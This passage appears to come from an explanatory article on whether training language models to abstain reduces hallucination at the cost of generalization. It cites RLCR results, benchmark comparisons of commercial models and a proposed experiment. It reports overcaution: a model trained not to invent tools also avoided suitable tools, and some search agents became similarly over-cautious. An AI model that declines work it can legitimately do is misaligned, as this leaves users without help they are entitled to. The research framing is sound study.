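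Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview answered about 70% of questions correctly on both an older version of AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of SimpleQA's short factual questions. Without knowing what share of questions the model declined, we cannot tell from these scores how often it gave a false answer.

### Whether fewer hallucinations mean less generalization

To test the claim that removing hallucinations makes a model worse at generalizing, researchers would have to train a model to abstain and then measure how well it handles problems it has not seen. Few studies do both. Research on abstention mostly uses questions about facts that a model has either learned or not, so it can measure how many known facts the model now withholds, but not whether the model has become worse at inference.

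The experiments with RLCR come closest. Some questions required combining information from two documents, and the researchers removed some of the relevant passages so that the model couldn't always find the answer. Others were mathematics problems. Models trained with RLCR solved about as many of both kinds as models with ordinary training, and their confidence ratings were much more trustworthy. Training a model to report its uncertainty, at least, doesn't seem to require giving up the ability to draw inferences.

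Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found a trade-off. When they trained a model to stop inventing tools, it also became less useful at tasks for which it did have suitable tools. This may have come from their training method. The model learned from pairs of good and bad responses, and it could have learned to avoid tools in general instead of checking whether a suitable one was available. Something similar seems to have happened to the search agents trained on too many unanswerable questions.

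Comparisons between commercial models offer broader but less controlled evidence. Artificial Analysis combines scores on science, coding and office work into an Intelligence Index, and has a separate index for models that write software. Both indexes consist largely of new problems. The table shows them alongside the hallucination rate.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Coding Agent Index | Hallucination rate |
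|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 53 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 55 | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 49 | 55% |

Carbon scores almost as high as Astra on the first index and slightly higher on the second, although Astra is over five times as likely to guess when it doesn't know a fact. The first index also tests general knowledge, which could favour a model that abstains, but the coding index does not have this problem. If a model had to guess at facts to solve new problems, Carbon should have scored far lower than Astra.

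Intelligence scores and hallucination rates also haven't moved together in OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher on the Intelligence Index than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its hallucination rate fell by nearly half. GPT-6.2 Astra scored another five points higher, but its hallucination rate rose. The companies change many things between models, including size and training data, so these comparisons can't show what changed the scores or the rates. They do show that a model can improve at a wide range of new tasks whether its hallucination rate rises or falls.

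None of these comparisons tests inferences about unfamiliar people, where caution is most likely to interfere with generalization. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model learned that Raul lives in Paris and then inferred that he speaks French. A model trained to decline questions about unfamiliar names might withhold that correct inference as well as a guess at his birthday. Researchers could test this by adding abstention training to the same experiment and then asking for both Raul's language and his birthday. A model that gave the language but declined to guess the birthday would have learned to abstain without losing the inference.
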